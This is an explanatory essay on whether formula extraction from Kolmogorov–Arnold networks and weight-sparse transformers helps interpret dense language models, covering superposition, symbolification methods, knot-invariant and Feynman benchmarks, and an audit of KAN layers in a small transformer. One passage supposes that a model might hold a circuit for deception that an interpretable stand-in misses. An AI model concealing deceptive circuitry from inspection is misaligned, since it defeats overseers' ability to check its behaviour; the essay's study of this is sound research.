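# What networks built for formula extraction can teach about interpreting ordinary transformers

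## Why formulas come out of some networks and not others

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. The people who train one can print every number in it and still have little idea what the whole calculation does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take trained networks apart to try to describe the algorithm inside. Most of them study networks trained in the standard way, an approach that *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls passive. A minority take what the paper calls an active approach, changing the architecture or the training so that the finished network will be easier to understand.

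Formula extraction means replacing a trained network, or part of it, with an explicit mathematical expression. The best-known networks built for it are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), introduced by Liu and colleagues. Every connection in a KAN carries a learned function of one variable, which a researcher can plot and sometimes recognise as a sine or an exponential. A later design, the weight-sparse transformer, yields small wiring diagrams instead of formulas. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes such models, which were trained at OpenAI with most of their weights forced to zero.

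Deployed language models are neither KANs nor sparse networks, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They are dense transformers, in which almost every weight is nonzero, and their makers have a strong financial reason to keep them that way. Liu and colleagues found that KANs train about ten times more slowly than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters, though they attributed much of the difference to unoptimised engineering. Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability. So how much does success on the purpose-built networks help somebody who wants to understand the ordinary ones?

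### One-variable functions on the connections

An ordinary network multiplies each signal by a weight as it passes along a connection, adds up what arrives at a node, and bends the sum with a fixed curve. A KAN does its bending on the connections. If a layer takes in the numbers x_1 to x_n, its j-th output is

y_j = Σ_i φ_ji(x_i)

Each edge function φ_ji is a learned curve in a single variable, and the node only adds the curves' outputs. Liu and colleagues build the curves from B-splines (polynomial pieces joined smoothly on a grid) plus a fixed smooth base function, and training adjusts the coefficients. Within a layer, x_1 therefore contributes to y_j through the same curve whatever the other inputs are, so a plot of that curve shows everything the connection does.

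Depth comes from stacking layers. One of the examples in the KAN paper is the function

f = exp( sin(x_1² + x_2²) + sin(x_3² + x_4²) )

which a three-layer KAN can hold exactly. Four edges in the bottom layer square the inputs and feed two nodes, two edges in the middle layer apply a sine to those sums, and a single edge at the top applies the exponential. Anyone who recognises the seven curves has the formula. In practice the researcher first prunes the weak edges and then swaps each surviving curve for a named operator, a step that goes by the name of symbolification.

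The design is named after a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain equals a finite composition of one-variable functions and addition. These one-variable functions can be jagged, even fractal, so machine-learning researchers long regarded the theorem as sound but useless. Liu and colleagues argue that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and built from a few simple pieces, so a somewhat deeper network may represent them with smooth curves. This is an assumption about the task as much as the architecture, because no network will produce a short formula for a function that has none.

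### What a transformer does instead

A transformer alternates two kinds of block, attention and feed-forward. The feed-forward block is the natural one to set beside a KAN layer. Up to an added constant, it computes

FFN(x) = W_out φ(W_in x + b)

Here x is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, W_in and W_out are matrices of weights, and φ, now without subscripts, is one fixed curve that every hidden unit shares. The network multiplies x by W_in before applying φ, so each hidden unit applies φ to a weighted sum of all the inputs.

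Plotting a hidden unit's output against one input at a time can hide what the unit computes, even when it has only two inputs. For example, a unit might compute φ(x_1 + x_2 − 1), where both inputs are between 0 and 1 and φ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. When x_2 is held at 0, the output is 0 for every value of x_1, and the same is true with the inputs swapped, so both plots are flat lines. But the unit outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, so it detects a conjunction that neither plot shows.

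Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, ran into this problem when they looked for something in an ordinary feed-forward block to compare with KAN edges. They varied one input coordinate at a time, held the contributions of the others at zero, and recorded the resulting curve for each pair of input and output. They acknowledge that these curves are an after-the-fact probe and not a faithful account of the circuit, because the hidden units' interactions can't be separated while the block is running. A KAN edge, by contrast, is part of the computation, and a researcher can delete or edit it.

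A dense transformer also has a formula, but not a short one in variables that mean something. Any feed-forward block can be written as a two-layer KAN in which the bottom layer's edge functions are straight lines with slopes from W_in, and the top layer's are copies of φ scaled by the entries of W_out. Liu and colleagues describe KANs as "nothing more than combinations of splines and MLPs", where an MLP is an ordinary feed-forward network. The ordinary baseline that Alves and Vicente trained is tiny by current standards, with vectors of 384 numbers and four times as many hidden units, yet each of its feed-forward blocks would have about 1.2 million edge functions if written this way. The resulting formula would be exact but would explain nothing.

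A transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for each position in the text, and every block adds its output to that vector. An attention head compares a query computed at one position with keys computed at others, turns the matches into proportions, and uses them to blend information from those positions into the stream. This involves multiplying quantities from different places in the text, so it does not reduce to a single sum of one-variable functions either. The variables are also harder to interpret, since a coordinate of the residual stream need not represent anything in particular, while a variable in a physics problem might be a mass or an angle. Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in the residual stream singles out its coordinates, so one could rotate them without disturbing the relevant computation, whereas the hidden layer of a feed-forward block has a privileged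 basis because the fixed curve acts on each unit separately.

### Superposition

Another reason to expect unlabelled coordinates is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input that the network tracks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) named this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and trained small networks on synthetic data to see when it occurs. Superposition helps when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, but according to the paper's abstract it also causes interference that the network has to filter out with a nonlinearity.

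Suppose a network has to store three features in a plane. It can give each its own direction, 120 degrees apart. Write a1, a2 and a3 for the strengths of the features, and lay the horizontal axis along the direction of feature 1. The two coordinates of the stored point are then

h_1 = a1 − a2/2 − a3/2

h_2 = (√3/2)(a2 − a3)

When feature 2 alone is active at strength 1, h_1 is −0.5. It is also −0.5 when feature 3 alone is active at strength 1, so no formula in h_1 alone can distinguish the two cases. The second coordinate, h_2, does distinguish them, since it is about 0.87 in one case and −0.87 in the other. But a researcher who inspects one coordinate at a time will describe h_1 as something that goes up for feature 1 and down for two unrelated features.

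Reading a feature along its own direction works better. When one feature is on, the reading is 1 along its direction and −0.5 along each of the other two, and a curve that sets negative numbers to zero filters out the false readings. This filtering degrades when features are on together. With features 1 and 2 both on, each reads only 0.5, and with all three on at equal strength, the stored point sits at the origin, as it would if none were on. Two numbers cannot distinguish every combination of three, so the scheme works only because features are rarely on together.

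If KAN edge functions were put on h_1 and h_2 and fitted perfectly, the expressions would be correct, but their arguments would still be mixtures of features. A formula extracted from such a layer has to be translated again, from coordinates to features, before it is very informative. Researchers attempt that translation on dense models with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a vector as a sum of a few directions out of a very large dictionary, but the losses are considerable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million directions. When the reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

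Superposition is less well established as an account of real language models than its popularity suggests. Barez and colleagues class it as a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether it is true or merely useful. Single neurons in language models do respond to several unrelated things, but this can happen even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and dictionary methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. The obstacle to formula extraction would remain even if superposition turned out to be false, because the mixing in W_in and the unlabelled axes of the residual stream are part of the architecture.

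### Three things that could carry over

Talk of whether results on purpose-built networks "transfer" to ordinary ones runs together claims that need quite different evidence.

A guarantee is a proven statement about a network's behaviour on a stated set of inputs, and provably safe AI systems would depend on such guarantees. Applying a KAN's guarantee to a dense transformer would require proving a relation between the two networks, for instance that their outputs never differ by more than a fixed amount on that set. Similar scores on test data would not be enough. Even for KANs, the central theorem in the KAN paper is conditional. Liu and colleagues prove that if a function can be written with sufficiently smooth edge functions, then some KAN with splines of order k on a grid of G intervals approximates it with an error of at most a constant times G^(−k−1). The exponent has the advantage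 of not depending on the number of inputs, although the constant may. The theorem establishes that a good KAN exists, but not that training will find it, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether a task like language modelling admits such a representation.

A mechanism is the algorithm a network uses to perform a task. It carries over if the dense transformer uses the same algorithm as the purpose-built one, and checking this requires looking inside the dense transformer. In interpretability research, universality is the conjecture that networks trained separately on similar tasks come to resemble one another. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, that networks share algorithms and recurring patterns of computation, from a strong version, that they share internal representations. They find decent support for the weak version and fragile support for the strong one.

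Methods for pruning a network, removing a part to see what changes (ablation), or scoring a proposed explanation can carry over to ordinary transformers even when mechanisms do not. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. The first step is easy in purpose-built networks because they are designed for it, but dense transformers lack that advantage. Testing is a better candidate for transfer, since we can check in any network whether a description predicts the effect of an intervention.

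### Two positions

The sceptical position is that formula extraction depends on properties dense transformers lack, so its success on purpose-built networks proves nothing about dense ones. The constructive position is that purpose-built networks show what a finished explanation looks like and give researchers cases with known answers for testing their tools. Both positions combine narrower claims from different works, and some of the same people contribute to both.

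The main source for the sceptical position is a passage by Barez and colleagues on what they call the proxy fidelity problem. Researchers often study a readable stand-in for a model, such as a sparse autoencoder. Two networks can give the same outputs by different internal routes, so the stand-in may contain circuits that the original lacks. The reverse error is worse for safety, since the original may contain a circuit for deception even if nobody finds one in the stand-in. Their argument concerns stand-ins trained to imitate a particular model, and it applies with more force to a KAN fitted to a physics equation, which imitates no language model. Alves and Vicente also support the sceptical position by describing inseparability and warning that a close curve fit is not yet a symbolic law. The original KAN claims were modest too. Liu and colleagues claimed better interpretability only for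 small-scale scientific tasks, and mentioned transformers with KAN layers ("kansformers") just as something one might propose.

Claims made by KAN enthusiasts also support the sceptic. *SW-KAN* (2026), which presents a new variety of KAN, describes the architecture as interpretable in a mathematically meaningful sense and not "merely post-hoc explainable". If that is right, the interpretability comes from the architecture, and there is no reason to expect it in a network without that architecture.

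The constructive position comes mainly from Gao and colleagues. They expect that weight-sparse models will probably never reach frontier capability, and propose using them as model organisms, simple specimens studied to help understand harder ones. They think it plausible that sparse and dense transformers share recurring circuit patterns, in which case researchers could learn from the sparse ones what to look for. They also suspect that automated interpreters, programs or AI systems that propose and check explanations without a human examining every part, lack simple units for describing computations, and that sparse circuits could supply them. Sharkey and colleagues list model organisms and benchmarks among the ways to check whether an interpretation is correct. Barez and colleagues have doubts about proxies, but count interpretability by design as one of three complementary lines of work.

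The sceptical position, that guarantees do not carry over, is compatible with the constructive position that methods do. As worded above, the sceptical position is probably right, since the existence of one network does not prove anything about another. The remaining disagreement is about mechanisms, where Gao and colleagues have a conjecture and the proxy argument gives a reason to doubt it. Only evidence from inside dense models can settle that disagreement.

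The claim about methods also has problems. One is that "known answers" covers two different things. If a researcher generates data from a formula and trains a KAN on it, she knows the formula beforehand, though the network may still have found another expression that fits. The circuits in a weight-sparse transformer are answers that people worked out afterwards, and they are only as good as the ablations that support them, which Gao and colleagues call an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Another problem is selection. Purpose-built networks are easy to read because their designers removed most of the mixing that makes dense transformers hard to read. A tool that fails on them is probably a bad tool, but success on them may not show that it can handle that mixing. The sparse models are a partial, unintended exception, because in the circuits for more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues still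 found concepts spread across several nodes that also did other work.

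## Recovering known formulas from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

The plainest test of formula extraction starts from a formula the researcher already has. She computes data from it, trains a KAN on the data alone, and compares the expression that comes out with the one that went in. Liu and colleagues set out a procedure for this when they introduced KANs, and later authors still treat it as the baseline to beat. Their worked example is small enough to follow from start to finish. The target is

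f(x, y) = exp( sin(πx) + y² )

A KAN needs only one hidden node for this function. One edge carries sin(πx) into the node, another carries y², and the edge leading out applies the exponential. Liu and colleagues write this shape as [2,1,1], for two inputs, one hidden node and one output. A scientist with real data wouldn't know the right shape in advance, so Liu and colleagues begin with a [2,5,1] network, which has 15 edge functions, 12 more than the formula needs.

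### From fifteen curves to three

The surplus has to shrink during training. In an ordinary network one would penalise large weights. Liu and colleagues penalise large edge functions instead, and define the size of an edge function as its average absolute output over the N inputs that reach it:

|φ|_1 = (1/N) Σ_s |φ(x_s)|

Summing this over the edges of a layer gives the layer's size, |Φ|_1, and adding that to the training loss pushes every curve towards zero. Liu and colleagues found this L1 penalty insufficient on its own, so they added the entropy of the layer:

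S(Φ) = − Σ_ij (|φ_ij|_1 / |Φ|_1) log( |φ_ij|_1 / |Φ|_1 )

The entropy depends only on how the edges share out the layer's total size. Take two edges of size 0.5 each, and compare them with a pair of sizes 0.9 and 0.1. The L1 penalty is 1 in both cases, but the entropy drops from 0.69 to 0.33, so training now has a reason to prefer one strong edge to two middling ones. The full objective is

ℓ_total = ℓ_pred + λ ( μ_1 Σ_l |Φ_l|_1 + μ_2 Σ_l S(Φ_l) )

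where ℓ_pred is the prediction error, l runs over the layers, and μ_1 and μ_2 are usually both 1. The constant λ controls how much accuracy the researcher will give up for sparsity. In the example, four of the five hidden nodes end up contributing almost nothing.

Pruning then removes whole nodes. A node's incoming score is the size of the largest edge function entering it, and its outgoing score is the size of the largest one leaving it. Pruning keeps the node only if both scores exceed a threshold, 0.01 by default. Requiring both makes sense because a node that receives a strong signal but passes nothing on cannot affect the output. Here the software removes four hidden nodes and leaves a [2,1,1] network with three curves.

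Next comes symbolification. A learned curve is rarely a bare sine, since the network may have shifted or stretched it on either axis. For each candidate function f, the software therefore takes samples of the edge's input x and output y (a single edge's, this time, and not the two variables of the target) and fits

y ≈ c f(ax + b) + d

The software searches over a grid of values for a and b, refines the grid, and finds c and d by linear regression. The user can choose f after looking at the plot or ask the software to suggest candidates. Once all three edges have named operators, the user trains the network again to adjust each edge's a, b, c and d, the only free numbers left. The software then composes the three expressions and prints the result, 1.0 exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

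### Where the researcher has to guess

Liu and colleagues describe the process through an imaginary user, Alice, who has to guess at several steps. She picks the starting shape and λ before seeing any results. The pruning threshold defaults to 0.01, which isn't guaranteed to separate useful nodes from useless ones. She names the three curves by eye, or accepts a suggestion from a list of functions that somebody chose beforehand, and she has to decide when to believe the answer.

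She can check her operators in this example because the loss falls to machine precision, the computer's rounding error, when they are right. Experimental data would contain noise, so the loss would level off near the noise level whether her operators were exactly right or merely close.

A physics problem in the same paper shows how much the guesses can matter. The task is to find the boundary between states in which disorder traps an electron and states in which the electron can move. For the hardest of the paper's three models, the theoretical boundary consists of one exponential and one hyperbolic cosine, and it classifies 98.6% of the states correctly. The automatic formula was a complicated nesting of sines, arctangents and exponentials. A user who imposed guesses about individual curves obtained simpler expressions, with accuracies of 97.7%, 96.6% and 95.4%. The last is a polynomial,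 and none has the form of the theoretical boundary.

A KAN can also recover a formula correctly but in an unfamiliar form. Its nodes only add, so it has to multiply and divide indirectly. When Liu and colleagues trained one on the product xy, the pruned network used the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²), and for x/y it used exp(log x − log y). They also designed a five-layer KAN by hand for the relativistic addition of velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), and found that pruning left only two layers. They explain the reduction by a trick physicists already know. The expression equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v), so the network can apply artanh to each velocity, add the results, and apply tanh to the sum. They see such shortcuts as possible discoveries, but caution that a smaller network may be harder to interpret because it compresses the information.

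### Seventeen knot invariants

The knot-theory experiment moves from synthetic data, generated from a chosen formula, to existing mathematical data. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one deforms the loop. One invariant is the signature, an even integer.

A good answer was already on record. As Liu and colleagues recount, a Google DeepMind team had trained an ordinary network to predict the signature from other invariants, and had measured which inputs affected the prediction most. Three stood out: the real and imaginary parts of a quantity called the meridional translation (call them p and q) and the longitudinal translation (call it L). Mathematicians working with the team then noticed that the signature closely follows the "slope",

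slope = L p / (p² + q²)

and proved a bound on the gap between the slope and twice the signature. So before Liu and colleagues trained anything, they knew which quantity to predict, which inputs mattered and what a good formula looked like.

Their KAN had 17 invariants as inputs, a single hidden node, and 14 outputs. With about 200 parameters it reached 81.6% test accuracy, against 78.0% for DeepMind's network with about 300,000. A KAN trained on only the three important inputs scored 78.2%. The difference in size is weaker evidence for KANs than it seems, because even an ordinary network needs far fewer parameters for this problem than DeepMind's had. A laboratory at Georgia Tech soon reached 80% with an ordinary network of only 60 parameters, an unpublished result that Liu and colleagues report beside their own.

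The KAN did show the important inputs at a glance, without a separate attribution method, because its diagram drew curves with smaller outputs more faintly. DeepMind's analysis had ranked q as the most important input, but the KAN ranked p first. Liu and colleagues checked by removing inputs, and found that p alone gave 65.0% accuracy and q alone 43.8%. They attributed the disagreement to subtle algorithmic choices.

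The formulas were less satisfying than the picture. The slope formula scores 83.1% when used to predict the signature. Automatic symbolification of the smallest KAN gave an expression that scored 62.6%, and a larger KAN gave one that scored 84.0%, slightly better than the mathematicians'. This better-scoring expression nests sines, tangents, an arctangent and exponentials inside one another, and nobody would guess from reading it that its values track a simple fraction almost perfectly (the squared correlation is 0.997). To get something resembling the slope, Liu and colleagues had to assume that the answer was one polynomial divided by another. The result, at 82.8%, was

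4.76 L p / (3.09 q + 6.05 p² + 3.54 q²)

This formula has the right numerator, but its denominator has an extra term and unequal coefficients. Another attempt used one KAN for the numerator and another for the denominator. It produced a formula that omitted q but still scored 77.8%.

Liu and colleagues also looked for relations without specifying which invariant to predict. They trained 200 KANs, using two penalty strengths and 100 random seeds, to tell real knots from shuffled data. The networks fell into three groups, each matching a relation mathematicians already knew. One of these relations, that a certain volume equals p times L, is true by definition. They acknowledge that they had "not discovered anything new yet".

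### Why edge-by-edge fitting is unstable

The knot formulas suggest a weakness that Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) studied directly in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. Standard symbolification fits each edge separately, and its choices can change with the random seed, the spline grid or the training settings. If the same data yield a sine in one run and a polynomial in another, neither formula is convincing as a scientific law.

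Part of the trouble is that several operators can fit the same curve, because the constants a, b, c and d make each candidate very flexible and the data cover only a limited range. For example, when y lies between −1 and 1, the expressions y² and 8 − 8 cos(y/2) never differ by more than 0.021. The second has the permitted form, with cosine as f, and a smaller value of a would allow an even closer fit. But at y = 10, the first gives 100 and the second about 5.7. A slight irregularity in the learned spline could determine which operator is chosen.

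The standard software allows a preference for simpler operators, which would help to break such ties. Sovrano and colleagues switched it off in their experiments, reasoning that complexity scores depend on how the library is written and could favour a wrong operator that scores as simple. That worry is fair, but switching the preference off also left their baseline without a safeguard some users would have had.

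The other part of the trouble is that a local fit takes no account of what happens downstream. Go back to exp(sin(πx) + y²), and suppose that the fitted operators inside the exponential are off by 0.05 in total. When x = 1/2 and y = 1, the argument should be 2, and the output error is

e^2.05 − e^2 ≈ 7.77 − 7.39 ≈ 0.38

When x = −1/2 and y = 0, the argument should be −1, and the same error changes the output by only about 0.02. Edge-by-edge fitting gives the two errors the same score. Worse, if the user replaces the inner edges with symbolic functions first and then retrains, the outer curve may bend to compensate for the error and no longer look like an exponential.

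Sovrano and colleagues measured the effect on ten physics equations from the Feynman collection, a standard benchmark based on Richard Feynman's textbooks. They repeated edge-by-edge extraction at one fixed setting with three seeds, and changing the seed also changed the split between training and test data. On task I.13.4, the mean squared error on test data averaged 1,310, with a standard deviation of 2,210. A different way of choosing the operators reduced the average to 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

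### Choosing operators by their effect on the whole network

Greedy in-context selection instead tests each operator inside the working network. It picks the most important edge that is still a spline, swaps in a candidate operator, trains the whole network briefly, records the error on held-out data, and then restores the network. After trying every candidate, it keeps the one with the lowest error and moves on to the next edge. An operator that fits the edge's curve well but disrupts the rest of the network should therefore lose to one that gives the network a lower error.

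Trying all 25 operators in the library, at 100 training steps per trial, takes 2,500 steps for each edge, whereas an ordinary training stage in the same experiments took 200. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the methods equal computing budgets.

To test robustness, they started from a reference configuration and varied the number of hidden units, the strength of the sparsity penalty, and the number of pruning rounds, one at a time. They did this for ordinary spline KANs and for FastKAN, a variant that builds its curves from Gaussian bumps. The median test errors over these runs were as follows.

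| Task | Splines, edge by edge | Splines, in context | Bumps, edge by edge | Bumps, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.9.18 | 0.0992 | 0.000248 | 0.00105 | 0.000337 |
| I.10.7 | 0.0736 | 0.00238 | 0.0452 | 0.00134 |
| I.12.1 | 9.49 | 0.0331 | 1.03 | 0.0212 |
| I.12.4 | 0.000381 | 0.000141 | 0.000327 | 0.000147 |
| I.13.4 | 69.4 | 0.643 | 9.59 | 1.02 |
| I.34.1 | 0.0188 | 0.00272 | 0.0857 | 0.00209 |
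| II.6.15a | 0.00258 | 0.00237 | 0.00223 | 0.00239 |
| II.6.15b | 0.000222 | 0.000216 | 0.000067 | 0.000168 |
| II.21.32 | 0.00113 | 0.0000325 | 0.000048 | 0.000066 |
| II.34.29a | 0.000217 | 0.000672 | 0.0000305 | 0.000487 |

Sovrano and colleagues' headline claim is that they cut median error by up to 99.8%. On I.12.1, that figure comes from comparing the first column with the last, so it combines the effects of the new selection method and the change from splines to bumps. Even there, in-context selection accounts for most of the reduction, since it alone lowers the spline error from 9.49 to 0.0331. On I.9.18, which is Newton's law of gravitation with the positions of the two bodies written out, the 99.8% comes from a like-for-like comparison of spline networks.

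In-context selection improves results on several tasks, but not all. Among spline networks, it had a lower median error than edge-by-edge fitting on nine of ten tasks, although the difference was negligible on II.6.15a and II.6.15b. On the tenth, II.34.29a, its error was about three times as high. Among bump networks, it had the higher error on four tasks, including II.34.29a, where its error was 16 times that of edge-by-edge fitting. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that for some targets the bumps produce curves that edge-by-edge fitting can already identify reliably.

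Every figure in the table is a prediction error, and a low error doesn't establish that the method found the planted formula. The cosine above, for example, would predict nearly as well as the square over a limited range. Sovrano and colleagues inspected the recovered expressions and describe them as more consistent, but they don't report how many were correct. They note that counting correct recoveries would require a rule for deciding when two expressions are the same, and they leave measures of structural agreement to future work.

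### Putting the operators into training

If splines tend to settle into shapes that no named function fits, the network could include the named functions from the start. Sovrano and colleagues tried this as an alternative to greedy selection that needs less computation. Each edge holds a weighted mixture of all 25 operators, training adjusts the weights, and the software gradually prunes the weak operators. This was the less reliable of their two methods. At the reference setting, it produced no successful runs on I.9.18 or I.13.4. They think this was probably because pruning removed good operators before the weights had settled.

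Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, keep the spline as one option among many. Every edge in their networks can draw on named functions, on polynomial and trigonometric series, and on a spline, each behind a gate that training can open or shut. The objective charges for every term the network retains:

½ log(MSE) + β k log(n) / (2n)

MSE is the mean squared error, n is the number of training examples, k is the expected number of retained parameters, and β sets the strength of the parameter penalty. In practice, a tiny constant added inside the first logarithm keeps it stable. A named function counts as one parameter, while a spline counts as its number of coefficients plus two, so the spline survives only where its better fit outweighs the larger penalty.

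They also propose a measure of edge readability called symbolic fidelity. It is the share of active edges that a short expression can match within a set tolerance, on the values that reach the edge. At their strict tolerance, an expression has to account for 99.99% of a curve's variation. In ordinary KANs trained on four real datasets, the median share of edges that a single named function could match was 10.5% for aircraft-wing noise and zero for concrete strength, power-plant output and the critical temperature of superconductors. The networks' predictions still explained over 90% of the variance on three of the four datasets.

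Softly symbolified KANs scored between 19% and 78% on the same measure, with little loss of accuracy. On the concrete data, the number of active edges fell from 448 to 61, while the variance explained fell from 0.915 to 0.894. The comparison favours the new method because the expressions used for scoring overlap with the dictionary used in training, as Bagrow and Bongard say. It also does not test the full procedure with pruning, because the ordinary KANs kept all their edges.

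Their experiments on the Nguyen benchmark, a set of short planted formulas, include the target x³ + x² + x. When an ordinary KAN had a single edge, a sum of two simple functions could always match the learned curve at the strict tolerance. When it had a hidden layer of three nodes, it still predicted perfectly to four decimal places, but the median share of edges that such a sum could match fell to zero. The network's input–output behaviour still matched the planted formula, but the formula could no longer be read off the edges. The approximation theorem for KANs does not rule this out.

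Including the library in training reduced accuracy on these targets. Bagrow and Bongard counted a prediction as good if its typical error was below 1% of the target's spread. Across 30 combinations of formula and network shape, ordinary KANs met this standard in 29 and softly symbolified ones in 23. On sin(x²)cos(x) − 1, the largest symbolified network explained about 80% of the variance, while the ordinary KAN explained practically all of it.

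*Symbolic—KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the spline. Each unit starts with several weighted sums of its inputs and applies a soft mixture of library functions to each sum. The mixtures sharpen during training until every unit keeps one weighted sum and one function. This gives up an important property of KANs, that each function acts on a single input. A unit therefore looks much like a hidden unit in an ordinary network, except that training has chosen its function from a library.

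Their method easily recovers x² from data, using the identity function followed by a square. For a harder target, sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4 cos(5x), it produced a network of sines, a cosine, a square and the function 1/(1 + x²), with a relative error of about 0.8%. These are key components of the target, as Faroughi and colleagues say, but finding them is a weaker result than recovering the formula. The library also already included 1/(1 + x²). In their test on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system, they supplied the form of the governing equations and left three constants unknown. The network fitted the trajectory, so the operators it chose describe the solution rather than the governing equations.

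### What a planted formula can and cannot establish

Generating data from a known formula lets a researcher check an extraction method against a correct answer, which is rare in interpretability. If the method returns a different function, she knows that it failed. If it returns the right one, she knows that it can succeed when the network's shape can represent the formula, the library contains the operators, and the data are clean enough to distinguish between near-equivalents. The network may still have taken different steps from the ones she had in mind, as it did for multiplication and velocity addition. To fix the steps as well, she would have to write the formula into the network's weights, which is a different kind of test.

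The library condition is easy to overlook because the person who plants the formula usually knows what to put in the library. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on exp(J_0(20x) + y²), where J_0 is a Bessel function, a wavy curve common in physics. The network learned the curve well, but a user whose library lacked Bessel functions could not have named it. Users can sometimes find the missing operator afterwards. Bagrow and Bongard trained their networks on sin(x)/x with 1/x left out of the library, and in three of the five runs a spline learned 1/x almost exactly, so fitting a formula to that spline later would reveal the omission.

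These results don't show whether an unknown function has a short formula. An extraction method will generally return an expression, and a good score for it proves little. One of Bagrow and Bongard's models of concrete strength predicts the effect of age partly through sine and cosine terms. Concrete doesn't strengthen and weaken in cycles, and they warn against reading the terms that way. The terms merely have a convenient shape over the range of ages in the data.

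A simulated food chain of three species gives a more worrying case. The true system's most important property is that it is chaotic, meaning that small differences between starting points grow over time. Under the strongest complexity penalty, every edge in the median network was readable at the strict tolerance with a three-term expression, and the error in predicting the next step was still tiny. These networks did best on every test of the edges alone. But their median growth rate for small differences was approximately zero, so in a typical run the chaos had disappeared.

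The same limits are more serious for KAN layers inside a language model, where nobody planted a formula and there may be no short one to recover. In the knot case, a proof about knots finally justified confidence in the slope formula, and that proof does not depend on what any of the networks computed.

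## Kolmogorov–Arnold layers inside language models

In July 2026, Alves and Vicente audited a language model small enough for them to reconstruct every edge function in it. The model is a transformer with six layers and a residual stream of 384 numbers, trained on 57,000 short exchanges with a chatbot that plays a fish. In each layer, they replaced the feed-forward block with one KAN layer that has 384 inputs and 384 outputs. This gives 147,456 edge functions per layer and 884,736 in total.

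They did not change the attention layers. Alves explains in *KAN for Language Models*, his slides on the project, that feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters and process each position in the text separately. It is less clear what splines would add to attention. The width of 384 was also a practical choice. The smallest GPT-2 is twice as wide, so each of its layers would have four times as many edges, and Alves considers a full audit infeasible at that size.

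### What the audit counted

Each curve in the audited model is a sum of six terms:

f(x) = w SiLU(x) + c_1 B_1(x) + … + c_5 B_5(x)

SiLU is the fixed base function, B_1 to B_5 are the splines, and training sets the six coefficients. Alves and Vicente computed every curve at 200 points across its grid, straight from the weights. They then scored its nonlinearity as

‖f − f_lin‖ / ‖f‖

where f_lin is a straight-line approximation and the double bars denote the root of the summed squares over the points. They counted a curve as nonlinear if it scored above 0.1, and 87.8% of the curves did. Only 0.4% had outputs small enough to count as inactive.

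The 87.8% figure is weak evidence that training made the curves nonlinear. When Alves and Vicente repeated the audit on BabyLM, a corpus of about ten million words chosen to resemble the language children encounter, 88.4% of the trained curves were nonlinear, compared with 88.7% in an untrained network. The curves they obtained by probing ordinary feed-forward blocks were also mostly nonlinear.

For their other headline figure, Alves and Vicente took the 50 most active edges in each layer, meaning those with the largest typical output, and tried to match each one with a formula from a library of six smooth functions. For 93.3% of these 300 edges, the best match had an R² (the share of a curve's variation that the match accounts for) of at least 0.99. They tested only about one edge in 2,900 and chose those edges for their strength, not at random, so the rate can't be extended to the other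 884,436.

The threshold is also fairly loose. An R² of 0.99 leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, which allows a typical error of a tenth of the curve's spread. The strict tolerance that Bagrow and Bongard used for their readability score allows an error of only a hundredth of the spread.

### How the grid makes the curves look simple

Alves and Vicente also found that four basic shapes, mixed in different proportions, reproduce 99.9% of the variation among the curves in each layer. The number of terms in the formula already guarantees most of this result, so it is weak evidence that the model learned a small vocabulary of functions.

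A spline of order 3 on a grid of G intervals consists of G cubic pieces, each with four coefficients. At each of the G − 1 joints, the neighbouring pieces must agree in value, slope and curvature, which removes three degrees of freedom. The number left over is

4G − 3(G − 1) = G + 3

The audited model has G = 2, so each spline has five free parameters, only one more than a single cubic. With the base function added, every edge function is a mixture of the same six shapes, so those six would reproduce all the curves perfectly whether or not the network had learned anything. Four shapes are enough for 99.9% in an untrained network too.

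To find out how much of the tidiness came from the small grid, Alves and Vicente trained the same architecture with larger grids. They trained these models for longer, until the loss settled, except at grid 20, where they stopped at 16,000 steps.

| Grid size | Free numbers per spline | Validation loss | Variation captured by four shapes | Top edges fitted at R² ≥ 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.288 | 99.9% | 97% |
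| 5 | 8 | 0.312 | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 13 | 0.371 | 75% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 23 | 3.02 | 62% | 1% |

The last model never reached a comparable loss, so its row is of little use here. Alves and Vicente treat the other three losses as comparable, which is questionable for grid 10, whose loss is 0.083 above grid 2's. But grid 5's loss is only 0.024 above grid 2's, and the share of top edges with a close fit still drops from 97% to 18.7%. With the finer grid, the network learned rougher curves that the library could not match.

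An untrained network provides another control. At grid 2, about 63% of its most active edges already pass the R² test, compared with 93% to 97% after training. On BabyLM, the figures are 64.3% and 92.8%. Training therefore makes the strongest edges easier to approximate, raising the pass rate by about 30 percentage points. Alves and Vicente keep this claim, but only for KANs with small grids. Other researchers can repeat the sweep, because ACS-USP's *KAN-LM Study* (2026), a release from Alves's group at the University of São Paulo, includes the trained models for all four grid sizes.

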